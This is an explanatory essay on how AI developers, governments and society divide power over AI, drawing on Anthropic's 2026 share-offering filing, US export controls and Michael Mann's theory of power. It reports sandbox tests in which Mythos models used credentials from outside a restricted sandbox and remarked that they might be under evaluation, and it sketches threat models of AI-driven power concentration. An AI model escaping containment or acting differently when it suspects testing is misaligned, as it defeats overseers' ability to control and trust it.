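# How AI developers, governments and society jointly shape the use of AI

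## The actors, and the decisions that put AI into use

An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote. The most capable models now write code, find security flaws and finish calculations that physicists had abandoned. It is less clear who decides what people use them for. A company trains the model, but with other people's money and on other companies' machines. Governments can buy, restrict or ban it. The nurses or programmers who would have to work with it can refuse to use it, and a town can object to the data centre. *Deployment* means making a trained model available for use, and it involves separate decisions about who gets access, on what terms and for which tasks, each of which different people can block.

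### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal describes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. Private money leads in AI, whereas public money led in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. Segal puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and private US investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The ratio of 33 to 1 is a poor measure of who does the research, because the first figure excludes defence and the second includes investment of every kind. The funding gap may matter less than the fact that people inside the companies understand a new model's strengths and weaknesses better than the officials who would regulate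 it.

Investors and suppliers overlap so much that they are hard to separate. Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic, rent it computing power, sell its models through their cloud services and compete with it using their own models. Further up the supply chain, Anthropic depends on advanced chips from Taiwan, especially those made by TSMC. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this dependence among the main risks the company has disclosed.

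Governments can both support and restrict AI companies. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to treating the two as natural enemies, and classify their dealings by who acts and whether the other side gains or loses. A state can subsidise a developer or give it priority for chips and electricity, but it can also fine the developer, break it up or control its exports. A company can supply a state with surveillance and military tools, or deter regulation by threatening to move abroad. The balance of power differs by country. Segal argues that in China the Communist Party is in command even where its interests and the companies' diverge. Most other governments have less leverage. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters and China had 15%, so other countries rely largely on foreign suppliers, who could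 cut them off in a dispute.

Societal actors are people outside developers and national governments who organise or act: workers, customers, litigants, voters, professions and campaign groups. Singh and Reuel's scheme does not treat them as parties in their own right. It describes the public as people for states to educate or keep uninformed. Anthropic's lawyers give societal actors more weight. The company warned investors that opposition to data centres has "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

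### One model, from money to withdrawal

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Two weeks earlier it had published the registration document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, so the model's funding is unusually easy to trace.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Investors therefore could not have quickly stopped a model by withholding money. They also have little voting power. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a single share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters once the company lists. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the shares of strategic business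 partners mostly carry no vote. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outside investors can still decline to join the next funding round or sell their shares.

Outsiders have more control over AI developers through the supply of computing power. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. They include at least $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A chip maker, a cloud company, a trade ministry or a failing power grid could each interrupt the supply. The commitments also influence Anthropic more gradually. Its income depends largely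 on how much customers use its models, while much of its computing bill is fixed, so it has a strong reason to release and sell models even if no supplier tells it to.

Testing comes next. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program inside. Most of the tasks could not be completed without leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. However, both versions remarked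 more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be under evaluation, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The low rating therefore rests partly on tests that the model may have recognised as tests. Outside testers can supply evidence and make a reckless release embarrassing, but the company decides for itself whether a model is safe enough, and it has told investors that it may get that wrong.

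At release, Anthropic turned one model into two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The developer therefore chooses who can use the riskier version. It also sets the terms of use, and software enforces many of them. Automatic filters in Fable block requests to write attack code and most biology research tasks, and pass these requests to an older model instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, so a single update changed what work was allowed for every user. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) borrows the phrase "technological management" for governing people by making unwanted acts impossible, rather than punishing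 them as a law would.

A developer can enforce its terms only where it can see how customers use its models. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including rival laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers. That would be around $2 billion of the $33 billion in revenue from the first nine months.

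Whether people adopt a model depends mostly on decisions made outside the company that developed it. Fable 5.2 reaches users through Anthropic's own platforms and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A cloud company could favour its own models in price or placement. Employers then decide whether to buy a model, and their staff decide how much to rely on it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used successive Claude models throughout 2026 to hunt for bugs. A customer like Mozilla can cut its use at any time, and because Anthropic expects to depend on a limited number of customers, losing a few would hurt the company.

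A developer can withdraw a model, and a government can force its withdrawal or stop using it. In June 2026 the US government used an export control to make Anthropic pull its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, though the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. That same month the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a clash over military use, Fortune (2026) reported. Because the department had other suppliers, it did not need to win the argument. It had a good *outside option*, which is what a party to a bargain is left with if there is no agreement.

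### A hospital case

An invented example shows how such moves combine. A developer has a model that ranks emergency department patients by urgency, and offers it to every public hospital in the country. The developer wants hospitals to run the model without staff supervising it, because that is how they would save money, and the savings determine how much it can charge.

The health ministry, which decides next, wants shorter queues and a smaller wage bill, but no minister wants to answer for the death of a patient whom the system ranked low in the queue. The ministry approves the system on condition that a nurse signs every ranking. It also cuts a fifth of the nursing posts in those departments because it expects the system to save money.

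The nurses' union then tells its members to sign nothing they have not checked against the patient, because they will take the blame for whatever they sign.

A year later, the nurses still examine everyone as they did before, but now they also compare their view with the model's before signing off. Queues are longer because fewer nurses are doing more work. The ministry has no improvement to show, and the developer is paid only what a second opinion is worth. The union has kept a nurse in every decision but has lost nursing posts. The software records each case in which a nurse overrules the ranking, and the developer trains its next version on these corrections.

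None of the parties wanted this outcome. Friedrich Engels described how such outcomes arise in his *Letter to Joseph Bloch, September 21, 1890*. Each person's will runs into everyone else's, and "what emerges is something that no one willed". He compared this to forces in mechanics, which together push an object in a direction that none of them has alone. Stronger parties have more influence on the result, so an outcome that nobody chose may still suit one party far better than another. The order of decisions also matters. If the union had bargained before the ministry gave its approval, the number of nurses might have been a condition of that approval.

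### Two definitions of power

Max Weber, the German sociologist, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever the means. Law, money and a refusal to sign all count as means. This definition identifies who had power in that hospital by who prevailed when the actors disagreed. The union prevailed over the developer on unattended ranking, and the ministry prevailed over the union on posts.

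The earlier definition does not cover the nurses' corrections, because nobody resisted their use, perhaps without noticing it. *Power in International Politics* (Barnett and Duvall, 2005) defines power more widely, as the production, through social relations, of effects that shape how far actors can determine their own circumstances. If the next version of the model needs nurses less, their refusal will have less effect, and under this definition that counts as power whether or not the developer planned it. The definition includes unintended effects, such as those on the civilian victims of a bombing campaign, who feel the bomber's power even though the bomber did not mean to hit them. It also includes power that works at a distance through rules, such as the signature requirement, which will go on shaping hospital work long after the minister who wrote it has left.

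Including effects that nobody intended in the definition of power makes it harder to say who should answer for them. Lazar reserves the word for relations between agents, and thinks other concepts can describe what social structures do to people. He also differs from Barnett and Duvall on persuasion. If the union had convinced the ministry, with evidence and no threats, that unattended ranking was dangerous, Lazar would call that a mild exercise of power, because it changed what the ministry believed. Barnett and Duvall would not count it as power. Weber's definition seems the clearest available for an open conflict, but it captures almost nothing of slow changes in what people are able to do.

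All of this concerns power *over* others. People also have power to get things done together, most plainly in a union. A nurse who refuses alone risks her job, but several thousand are hard to replace if they refuse together. Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* argues that the capacity to bring about outcomes with other people's help is itself social power, and that this power and power over others can each be the basis of the other. The nurses' power with one another gave them power over the ministry. Across the hospital, the developer, the ministry and the staff could only have shortened queues together, because the developer has no patients, the ministry has no model, and neither can treat anyone without staff.

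### Where the theories part

Writers on AI and power mostly agree that many actors shape how AI is used. They disagree about the result, starting with who prevails when a developer and a state conflict. Segal sees no predictable balance between the two in the United States, and quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer's view that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. Other scholars whom Singh and Reuel review doubt that such companies will ever replace states, but accept that companies may capture or ignore them.

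A separate dispute is whether societal actors matter. The union in the example changed how hospitals used the model, but it had leverage because the hospitals still needed nurses. Theorists will see unions, voters and customers as a lasting check if they expect that need to continue, and as a source of delay if they expect AI to remove it.

Both camps cite history, and their conclusions depend heavily on the examples they choose. The English East India Company looks like a precedent for companies that rival states, but it had a private army and collected taxes, while Anthropic does neither and rents most of its computing power. Others cite the rulers who built European states through war, and ask whether governments will absorb AI developers in a similar way.

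The last disagreement is about whether dividing power makes AI safer. Dividing it among many parties seems prudent if each can stop a dangerous release. But dividing it among developers can reduce safety, because a company that holds back leaves its rivals free to go on. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned investors in a filing that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that Anthropic will not slow the pace of development on its own.

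## Power as overlapping networks: Michael Mann's theory

In his four-volume history, *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four sources of power and argues that a party can have plenty of one and almost none of another. Saying that developers, governments and the public divide power over AI can obscure this, because it suggests that they hold larger or smaller shares of a single thing. Mann's theory is not about AI, but it is useful here because a company and a state often want different things from the same technology and have different means of getting them.

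### Networks instead of societies

People need others in order to eat, raise children, worship, defend themselves and settle disputes. In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann (1986) argues that each need draws them into a network of relations, and that these networks need not cover the same people or territory. A church may have members on five continents, while a tax office can collect only up to the border. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to talk about American or Chinese society, as people usually do, as though its economy, government, religion and army were parts of a single unit within one border. Human beings, in his phrase, are "social, but not societal". In *The sources of social power revisited*, Mann (2006) still rejected "society" as a starting point, because the boundaries of the four sources of power rarely coincide.

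The networks do tend to become linked. A factory needs courts to enforce its contracts and somebody to protect it from looters, so people tie economic, legal and military arrangements together. Where the ties are close, something like a single society appears, though it is never complete. The publisher of Mann's second volume says he sees human society as "a patterned mess".

Networks consist of people in organisations, and ideas have effects only through these networks. Schroeder writes of ideology that "if it is not in a network or an organization, it can't do anything" in his *Introduction* to *An Anatomy of Power* (2006), a collection of essays on Mann. Mann therefore doubts that the message of the French Revolution changed much outside France. The organisations that carried it did not reach far enough, and France lost the war in 1815.

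### The four sources

Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and it works through churches and political movements. In the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (2012), Mann argues that uncertainty gives ideologies their hold on people. Nobody can prove that a god exists or that a socialist future would work, so people rely on beliefs that express their hopes and fears. They are most open to new ideologies in a crisis, when familiar ideas have stopped working and the alternatives are untested.

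Economic power comes from meeting material needs and covers everything from extracting raw materials to consuming the finished product. *Sources of power*, a set of University of Sussex lecture notes, names markets and corporations as its main forms. Military power is organised violence for defence or attack, and guerrilla bands can exercise it as well as armies. Political power is the central regulation of a territory. Mann reserves the term for states, so a company that lobbies a minister is trying to influence political power rather than exercising it.

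*Power and Leadership* (Bar-Yam, 2018) distinguishes the four kinds of power by why the weaker party gives way. People yield to economic power for a reward and to military power to avoid harm. They yield to political power because they expect the group to do better with somebody in charge, and to ideological power because it has changed what they value. Rewards and threats can be hard to tell apart. Someone who owns the only water supply can coerce people just by offering to sell it, so economic power depends heavily on what alternatives the other side has.

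Real organisations mix sources of power, which Mann called the "promiscuity of organizations and functions" (quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Four Power Networks Theory of Michael Mann*). Modern capitalist states, for instance, are economic as well as political organisations, whereas medieval European states did little besides politics.

### Collective, extensive, authoritative

Mann also distinguishes ways in which power works, whatever its source. In his terms, the nurses in the invented hospital had *distributive* power over the ministry and *collective* power with one another. According to Mann, the world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010 because of a huge rise in collective power over nature.

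*Extensive* power organises many people over a large area, while *intensive* power gets strong commitment from those involved. Schroeder illustrates extensive power with medieval Christendom, which covered much of Europe but held it together loosely, and intensive power with fascist paramilitaries, which were smaller and demanded far more of their members.

*Authoritative* power works by command and conscious obedience, as when an officer gives an order. *Diffused* power spreads without anyone commanding it. For example, a fall in the price of wheat can drive a farmer off his land, and he may well see this as a fact of nature.

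Mann's best-known distinction is between two kinds of state power. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) defines *despotic* power as what rulers may do without negotiating with groups in society, and *infrastructural* power as what a state can actually carry out across its territory. In principle, a Chinese emperor owned all of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it, but in practice he could act only against people his officials could find. A modern democracy has less despotic power, since it may not execute its critics, but more infrastructural power. It can, for example, tax people's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

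Despotic and infrastructural power vary independently, so Mann distinguishes four types of state. A feudal state has little of either. An imperial state, such as Rome, has despotic power but needs help to reach far into everyday life. Capitalist democracies come close to the bureaucratic type, which has strong infrastructural power and weak despotic power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended towards the authoritarian type, which is strong in both. He suspects that despotism somewhat reduced these two regimes' infrastructural power, since neither mobilised its people in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

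States use the same means of power as everyone else, namely force, money and ideas. In Mann's view, their independence comes from being the only organizations with central authority over a bounded territory. General Motors, he remarks, controls the assembly of cars and some of the life chances of its workers and customers, but it does not rule the land around Detroit. A state also does several jobs at once, such as keeping order and maintaining roads, for groups that want different things, so its officials can play these groups off against each other.

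### Why people comply, and where new power comes from

Mann argues that the few can rule the many because of *organisational outflanking*. Most people comply because they have no organisation of their own that would let them do otherwise, and other people control the organisations they do belong to. Their obedience is therefore poor evidence that they consent. A peasant may hate his lord, know that the peasants in the next valley hate theirs, and still pay his dues because he has no way to get everyone to refuse on the same day.

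The nurses escaped outflanking because they had a union. Most users of AI models have no similar organization. Any Fable user could have cancelled when Anthropic changed the filters, but users had no body that could bargain over the rules for all of them.

Mann uses outflanking to explain why arrangements last, and *interstitial emergence* to explain how they change. In the gaps between established networks, people pursuing their own goals build relations that those running the old institutions did not plan for and may not notice. His main example is the European bourgeoisie, the merchants and manufacturers of the towns. They dealt with landowners, tenant farmers and rich peasants, and treated the resources of all of them as goods to buy and sell. In doing so they created new capitalist networks, rather than simply climbing to the top of feudal society. Some of these networks stayed within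 a single state's borders, while others stretched much further.

### What frontier developers have

The table below applies the four sources to frontier developers. It fits Anthropic best. Google owns its own cloud business, so it borrows less.

| Source | What developers hold | What they borrow | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Models, expert staff, paying customers | Investors' money, rented computing power, chips made in Taiwan | In most cases, control over their own supplies |
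| Ideological | Influence over what users read; a reputation for knowing where AI is heading | Credibility from outside testers | A following that would make sacrifices for them |
| Military | Models able to write attack code | Protection by the forces of the states they operate in | Armed forces |
| Political | Rules that software enforces on their own users | Courts and contract law | Territory, taxes, authority over people who are not customers |

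AI developers' economic power is the most obvious, but much of it depends on other companies' property. Their ideological power is easier to underrate. Very capable AI has no track record, so officials and the public have to rely on plausible but untested accounts of what it will do, and many of the people who supply these accounts work for developers. Mann expects ideologists to do well in roughly this situation. Still, the influence is extensive and diffused, with little intensity, since millions of people may pick up a model's way of putting things but few would risk their jobs for its developer.

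The entry for attack code needs a qualification because, in Mann's theory, a weapon is not military power without people organised to use it. A developer with a dangerous model but no force of its own has something armies want, which gives it economic bargaining power.

Developers come nearest to political power when they enforce their terms of use, because they make rules, detect breaches and punish them. Mann allows that economic organisations can turn into "mini-states", as feudal estates did when they took over justice and military levies from weak kings. But the worst penalty a developer can impose by itself is to ban a person from its service.

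Mann describes the medieval state as governing largely through infrastructure that independent magnates, clerics and towns provided by contract and controlled themselves. A ministry that depends on a model rented from a developer is in a somewhat similar position. The likeness is weak at present, because the Department of War was able to replace Anthropic for most of its AI work in 2026, while a medieval king could not replace his magnates in the same way. It would be stronger if only one supplier were good enough, or if the officials who could do the work without a model had left.

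Much of the history of frontier developers fits Mann's idea of interstitial emergence. They built their business before legislators had settled how to classify general-purpose models, and they made a new product from material that others had produced for other purposes, above all published writing. Their networks of chip makers, cloud companies and customers also extend beyond any one regulator's jurisdiction.

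However, Amazon and Google were already among the largest companies in the world when they bought shares in Anthropic and began renting it computing capacity, so this network hardly grew up unnoticed by established corporations. That counts less against interstitial emergence than it may seem to, because the bourgeoisie also depended on landowners' resources. The bourgeoisie was a new power because it set up relations with rules of their own, which feudal institutions could not manage. Developers have done this only in part. Their shares, contracts and leases are ordinary capitalist instruments, and in June 2026 an ordinary export control was enough to remove two of their most advanced models from use. The better candidate for interstitial emergence may be what customers are building with the models, such as offices in which software agents pass work to one another, an arrangement that neither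 labour law nor company hierarchies were designed for.

Mann's history of writing bears on how long AI developers can keep their advantage. In Mesopotamia, officials first used writing to keep accounts, and it strengthened despotic rule. Once simpler scripts existed, traders and village priests took up writing, and it helped undermine the empires it had served. Techniques have also spread from companies to states. The Soviet state, for example, ran accounting and surveillance systems much like those Western companies had pioneered. Mann concludes that such techniques generally spread beyond the organisations that invented them. This may already have started with AI, since rivals have probably trained models on Claude's answers. But a scribe needed only clay and a reed, while training a frontier model takes vast numbers of chips and the electricity to run them, which could slow the spread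 considerably.

### A map of how AI could concentrate power

Some writers on AI risk have used Mann's four sources to map how AI might lead to an extreme concentration of power. They assume for the sake of argument that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, and ask what those operators could then do. The main driver is automation. Rulers and owners have always needed many other people to cooperate, and those people can resist, as when soldiers refuse an order or officials delay it. If machines do the work, whoever controls them no longer needs to bargain. AI could add to this concentration by speeding up AI research itself, which might give one company or country a decisive lead.

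The map traces how automation would affect each source of power. In the economy, income would move from labour, which now receives about 55% of GDP, to the far smaller group who own capital. It would matter little to workers whether the gains went to AI companies, chip makers or other businesses, since all belong to owners of capital. Drone armies would take power from soldiers. AI systems that persuade better than people would take it from human speakers, although a lasting preference for human company might limit this.

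Political power is the last of Mann's four sources, and the other three can all be used to gain it. Wealth buys political influence, force can seize office, and persuasion wins votes. The same writers think political institutions are the ones most worth defending, because a state can also redistribute what the other sources have concentrated. They would require several parties to authorise important actions, and perhaps give AI systems different allegiances so that the systems check one another.

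Mann gives only partial support for the idea of convergence. He recognises the map's endpoint, an authoritarian state in which all significant power has to pass through the state's chain of command. But he finds no general trend towards it. Infrastructural power has grown over the centuries, while despotic power has risen and fallen. The map is more original in what it implies about the drawbacks of despotism. If Mann is right that the Nazi and Soviet regimes lost some reach by ruling despotically, a likely reason is that unwilling people work badly. Software that neither tires nor objects would remove that problem, and a ruler could then have both kinds of power in full. For this to happen, the machines would have to replace nearly everyone whose cooperation matters, including the people who maintain them, and obey whoever is in charge.

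### Is military power separate?

Most social theorists recognise economic, ideological and political power. The most distinctive part of Mann's model is military power, which he adds as a fourth source. Schroeder calls its separation from political power "contentious", and the sociologist Gianfranco Poggi recognises only the first three. Poggi's chapter in the collection Schroeder introduces is subtitled "a defence of the holy trinity from Mann's military attack" (as listed by the bookseller Schweitzer Online). The argument for three sources is that modern states claim a monopoly of organised violence, so an army seems to be an instrument of political power.

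Mann had already given two replies in 1984. First, armed force does not need a state, since some effective fighting forces, such as guerrillas and warrior bands, have no central territorial organisation. Second, force has a different range from government. An army can control daily life only near its own troops and supply lines, but it can punish disobedience much further away. Britain had defeated Argentina in the Falklands and could do so again, but it could not give the islands a political future by force.

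These replies show that soldiers and administrators can do different things at different distances. They are weaker evidence that military and political power are separate inside a stable modern state, where generals take orders from ministers. Poggi himself concedes some military autonomy, however. According to a summary of his *Forms of Power* on Wordtrade, military elites tend to use organised coercion for their own ends, which is roughly the autonomy Mann has in mind.

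For AI, the distinction is useful mainly because it keeps people from judging an action by the name of the department that took it. When the Department of War moved its work to other suppliers, it used economic power as a large customer, without violence or a new law. The export control of June 2026, by contrast, was an exercise of political power, also without military force.

Other critics say Mann's list of sources of power is too short because it leaves out kinship, which still organises voting blocs and political dynasties in India.

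### Does the classification predict anything?

Stephanson, in *Empire edgemanship*, calls Mann's scheme "the Michael Mann Machine". The name seems apt because nearly any event has some ideological, economic, military and political aspect, so sorting it into these four categories may add little. Schroeder's criticism is more specific. In Mann's account of how modern Europe arose, military pressure strengthened the state, the state promoted economic growth, and growth extended the state's reach. Schroeder thinks this may well be true, but that a chain of causes in one part of history does not amount to a theory of society.

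Mann replies that no laws of social development are available, because the years from 1914 to 1945 were too uneven, the supposed trends were mostly Western, and much depended on accidents. A crisis such as the First World War came about when several chains of causes met. Historians can explain each chain separately, but nothing explains why they met when they did. A small group of statesmen then made the decision to go to war, not very rationally. Notes from a seminar at the University of Wisconsin add that when several kinds of organisation act together, their effects interact, so nobody can work out how much each contributed to the result. These arguments are reasonable, but they also make the theory harder to refute.

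Mann has wavered on how independent the sources of power are. In 2006 he wrote that they have some causal autonomy but are too closely entwined to have "logics of development". Mann (2016), in *Response to the critics*, gives each source "its own distinct logic of development". If economic power follows its own logic, AI forecasters can project automation some years ahead without knowing what governments and armies will do, whereas the 2006 view implies that they can't.

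Bar-Yam tries to derive a prediction from the four types of power. In ancient empires one person, such as Caesar, held all four, while in an idealised democracy different people hold them. He infers from this separation over time that dividing the types gives a society some competitive advantage, at least in certain conditions, and he expects the public to suffer when one type dominates. The idea is interesting, but the trend cannot confirm the advantage because he inferred the advantage from that same trend.

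Mann holds that no single source of power can determine the overall structure of a society. His theory therefore conflicts with the prediction that the first company to automate the economy would rule for that reason alone. He would ask which armed force and which administration would obey the company. People who accept all four sources can still disagree about who holds the most power. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the American sociologist Domhoff uses them to explain what he regards as class domination in the United States. He traces it to a history in which economic and political networks gradually subordinated the other two.

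### Should AI count as an actor?

Mann's networks consist of people. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose that some advanced AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They trace power among the four in five forms: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. The second and third seem to divide up what Mann calls ideological power, and the last two roughly match political and military power. (For Mann "authoritative" describes any power that works by command, so the word means different things in the two schemes.)

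They begin by arguing that legislators keep fitting AI into older legal categories. The European Union's AI Act, for example, regulates AI partly as a product that must pass safety checks and partly as infrastructure or an intermediary. Each category fits AI only in part. Product rules apply mainly when a system reaches the market, after its designers have made the choices that matter most. Data protection law deals with harm to individuals, so it does little about changes in what a whole public believes. Meanwhile, AI systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and trade shares with very little human involvement. The three argue that earlier technologies made existing actors stronger, whereas these systems exercise power themselves. They propose checks and balances among all four actors, modelled on a federal constitution, but only for liberal democracies with market economies.

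Their claim is about how AI functions, not whether it is conscious or a legal person. States and corporations are treated as actors too, although nobody thinks they have minds. Anthropic's sandbox tests lend the claim some support, because Mythos models sometimes got round their restrictions, which a simple tool such as a hammer does not do. By Weber's definition of power, such a system has at least a small part of what an actor needs.

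However, the comparison with states and corporations also counts against them. Mann treats a state as an actor only "in the person of" its elite, who have their own interests, control its resources and tend to stay in their posts. A deployed model has no such group. Thousands of customers run copies of it at the same time under conflicting instructions, it owns nothing, and its developer can retrain or withdraw it. A bank whose system refuses a loan chose that system, set its limits and keeps the money.

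The practical worry is that, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out, the law has no clear account of who is responsible when a company's AI is in effect making the decisions. Naming the AI as an actor might expose this gap, but it would also let the company blame the AI. Their comparison with cryptocurrency suggests a more modest remedy. British courts and regulators tried several old categories for digital coins and eventually recognised a new form of property, without needing to recognise a new kind of participant in society.

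For most present uses, it seems more accurate to treat AI systems as part of how companies and states act. That would change if a system kept pursuing aims that none of the people responsible for it had set, and could hold on to money or computing power while they tried to stop it.

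## Three accounts of power between states and AI developers

Mann's theory suggests that companies and states hold different kinds of power, but it does not explain who prevails when they want different things from the same model. Some writers think states ultimately prevail because they command force and law. Others think developers do, because governments depend on skills and systems they cannot replace. A third view is that the conflict is exaggerated, since states and developers have mostly made each other stronger. Much of the disagreement is about what each side would have left if cooperation broke down, and a simple rule from bargaining theory can make that part precise.

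### Force and law

A data centre is on some state's territory, and the people who run it are subject to that state's police and courts. Singh and Reuel cite Max Weber's definition of the state by its "monopoly over the legitimate use of force". No AI developer has anything similar. A company can refuse a minister's request, but once the request becomes a legal order and the courts uphold it, the company must obey, leave the country or close.

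*Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, gives three reasons why a state might insist on this authority. Terms such as "autonomous weapon" are vague, and democracies normally leave it to legislatures, courts and commanders, not vendors, to decide what they cover. If every supplier sets its own limits, a military operation may comply with one company's rules and break another's. A supplier that can suspend its service in a crisis also has power over the state that voters did not give it. Fried does not conclude that governments should have unlimited discretion, or that companies should have no say.

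These are reasons the state ought to decide. Whether it can make a developer comply depends on its legal powers, which in the United States differ a good deal in what they can compel.

The mildest way for a government to put pressure on an AI developer is to stop buying from it. A government can also shut a supplier out, as the Department of War did in early 2026 after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts. Defence contractors then had to certify that they were not using Claude in their work for the department. Exclusion can reduce a developer's revenue and unsettle its other customers, but it cannot make the developer supply anything. It is also a weaker threat against a company with many private buyers. In the year to the end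 of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Courts may also overturn an exclusion, and they have so far split over this one, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

Export controls are more abrupt. The order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from two models. According to Fried, Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. An export control can only forbid, but a government can offer to lift a ban in exchange for something it could not have ordered directly. The Commerce Department reportedly lifted this one after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and give the government early access to its future models.

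The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the main US law for making companies produce things. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other work. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use it to change Anthropic's terms of service. The most useful discussion of what that could achieve is *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer who says they are not a lawyer. The Act suits an order for a model that already exists. It is much less clear that it covers a product nobody has made yet, which a military version of a model may be. If a model has learned in training to refuse certain requests, the developer would have to retrain it rather than just remove a filter, and officials could not write a precise specification of the result they wanted.

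Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership, would go furthest. It would probably need an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority for his seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The US constitution also requires compensation, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion at the price investors paid in November 2026. The state would get the buildings, chips and models, but the researchers could resign the same day. Many of them could be working for a rival within weeks, because California does not enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

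Officials can also put pressure on AI developers less openly. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's list of political risks includes investigations, selective enforcement of rules, visa decisions that affect its staff, and unfavourable treatment in procurement. The blogger jhallard adds delays to building permits and pressure on chip makers to serve a more obedient rival first. Such measures need no new law and are hard to challenge, because an official can usually give another reason for a slow permit. They work better for holding one company back than for bringing another to the frontier.

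### What a government cannot seize

Coercion may therefore ruin what the government wants. In jhallard's thought experiment, officials first use a priority order to get an existing model on their own terms. Within a quarter, that model is no longer among the best. They demand the newest one, find that it refuses some military tasks, and after a legal fight compel the developer to retrain it. Staff obey, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave, and the teams they led have to reorganise. Investors see a new political risk and pay less for the shares, which makes the company's computing contracts look unaffordable. To prevent a collapse, the government guarantees the contracts. In return it takes board seats and imposes security clearances and audits, but the company it now controls is no longer at the frontier.

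The argument rests on *tacit knowledge*, skills that people cannot fully write down. There is no reliable recipe for building a frontier model, so a lot depends on particular people's judgement about which experiments to run. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each, but it was still behind in early 2026.

Events have so far contradicted one step of the scenario, in which investors take fright before the government has seized any chips. Anthropic's clashes with the government in February and June 2026 did not stop it from selling shares in November in a record $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Either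 they thought the government would not go much further, or they thought the company could bear it. Nobody has yet tried harsher steps, such as forced retraining, so the scenario's prediction that researchers would leave remains a well-informed guess.

Those who think the state has the last word can reply, as jhallard does, that the government can wait. Developers are trying to automate their own research, and as they succeed they will have fewer people whose departure would hurt them. A government finds it hard to coerce 200 irreplaceable researchers, but it has decades of practice managing contractors run by 15 executives. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so this automation is well under way in programming. Yet the company's headcount grew by about 170% over the same year. Writing code is also the easiest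 part of the work to automate, and the people with leverage are those who decide what the code is for.

### The decisive position of developers

Governments can take an AI model off the market, but they depend on developers to build a better one. Ian Bremmer built a theory of world politics on this kind of dependence. In 2021, he summed up his argument in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, describing a *technopolar* world in which a handful of technology companies have gained enough power to take control over societies, economies and even national security away from states. He contrasted this world with the order after the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, in which territorial states were the only sovereigns.

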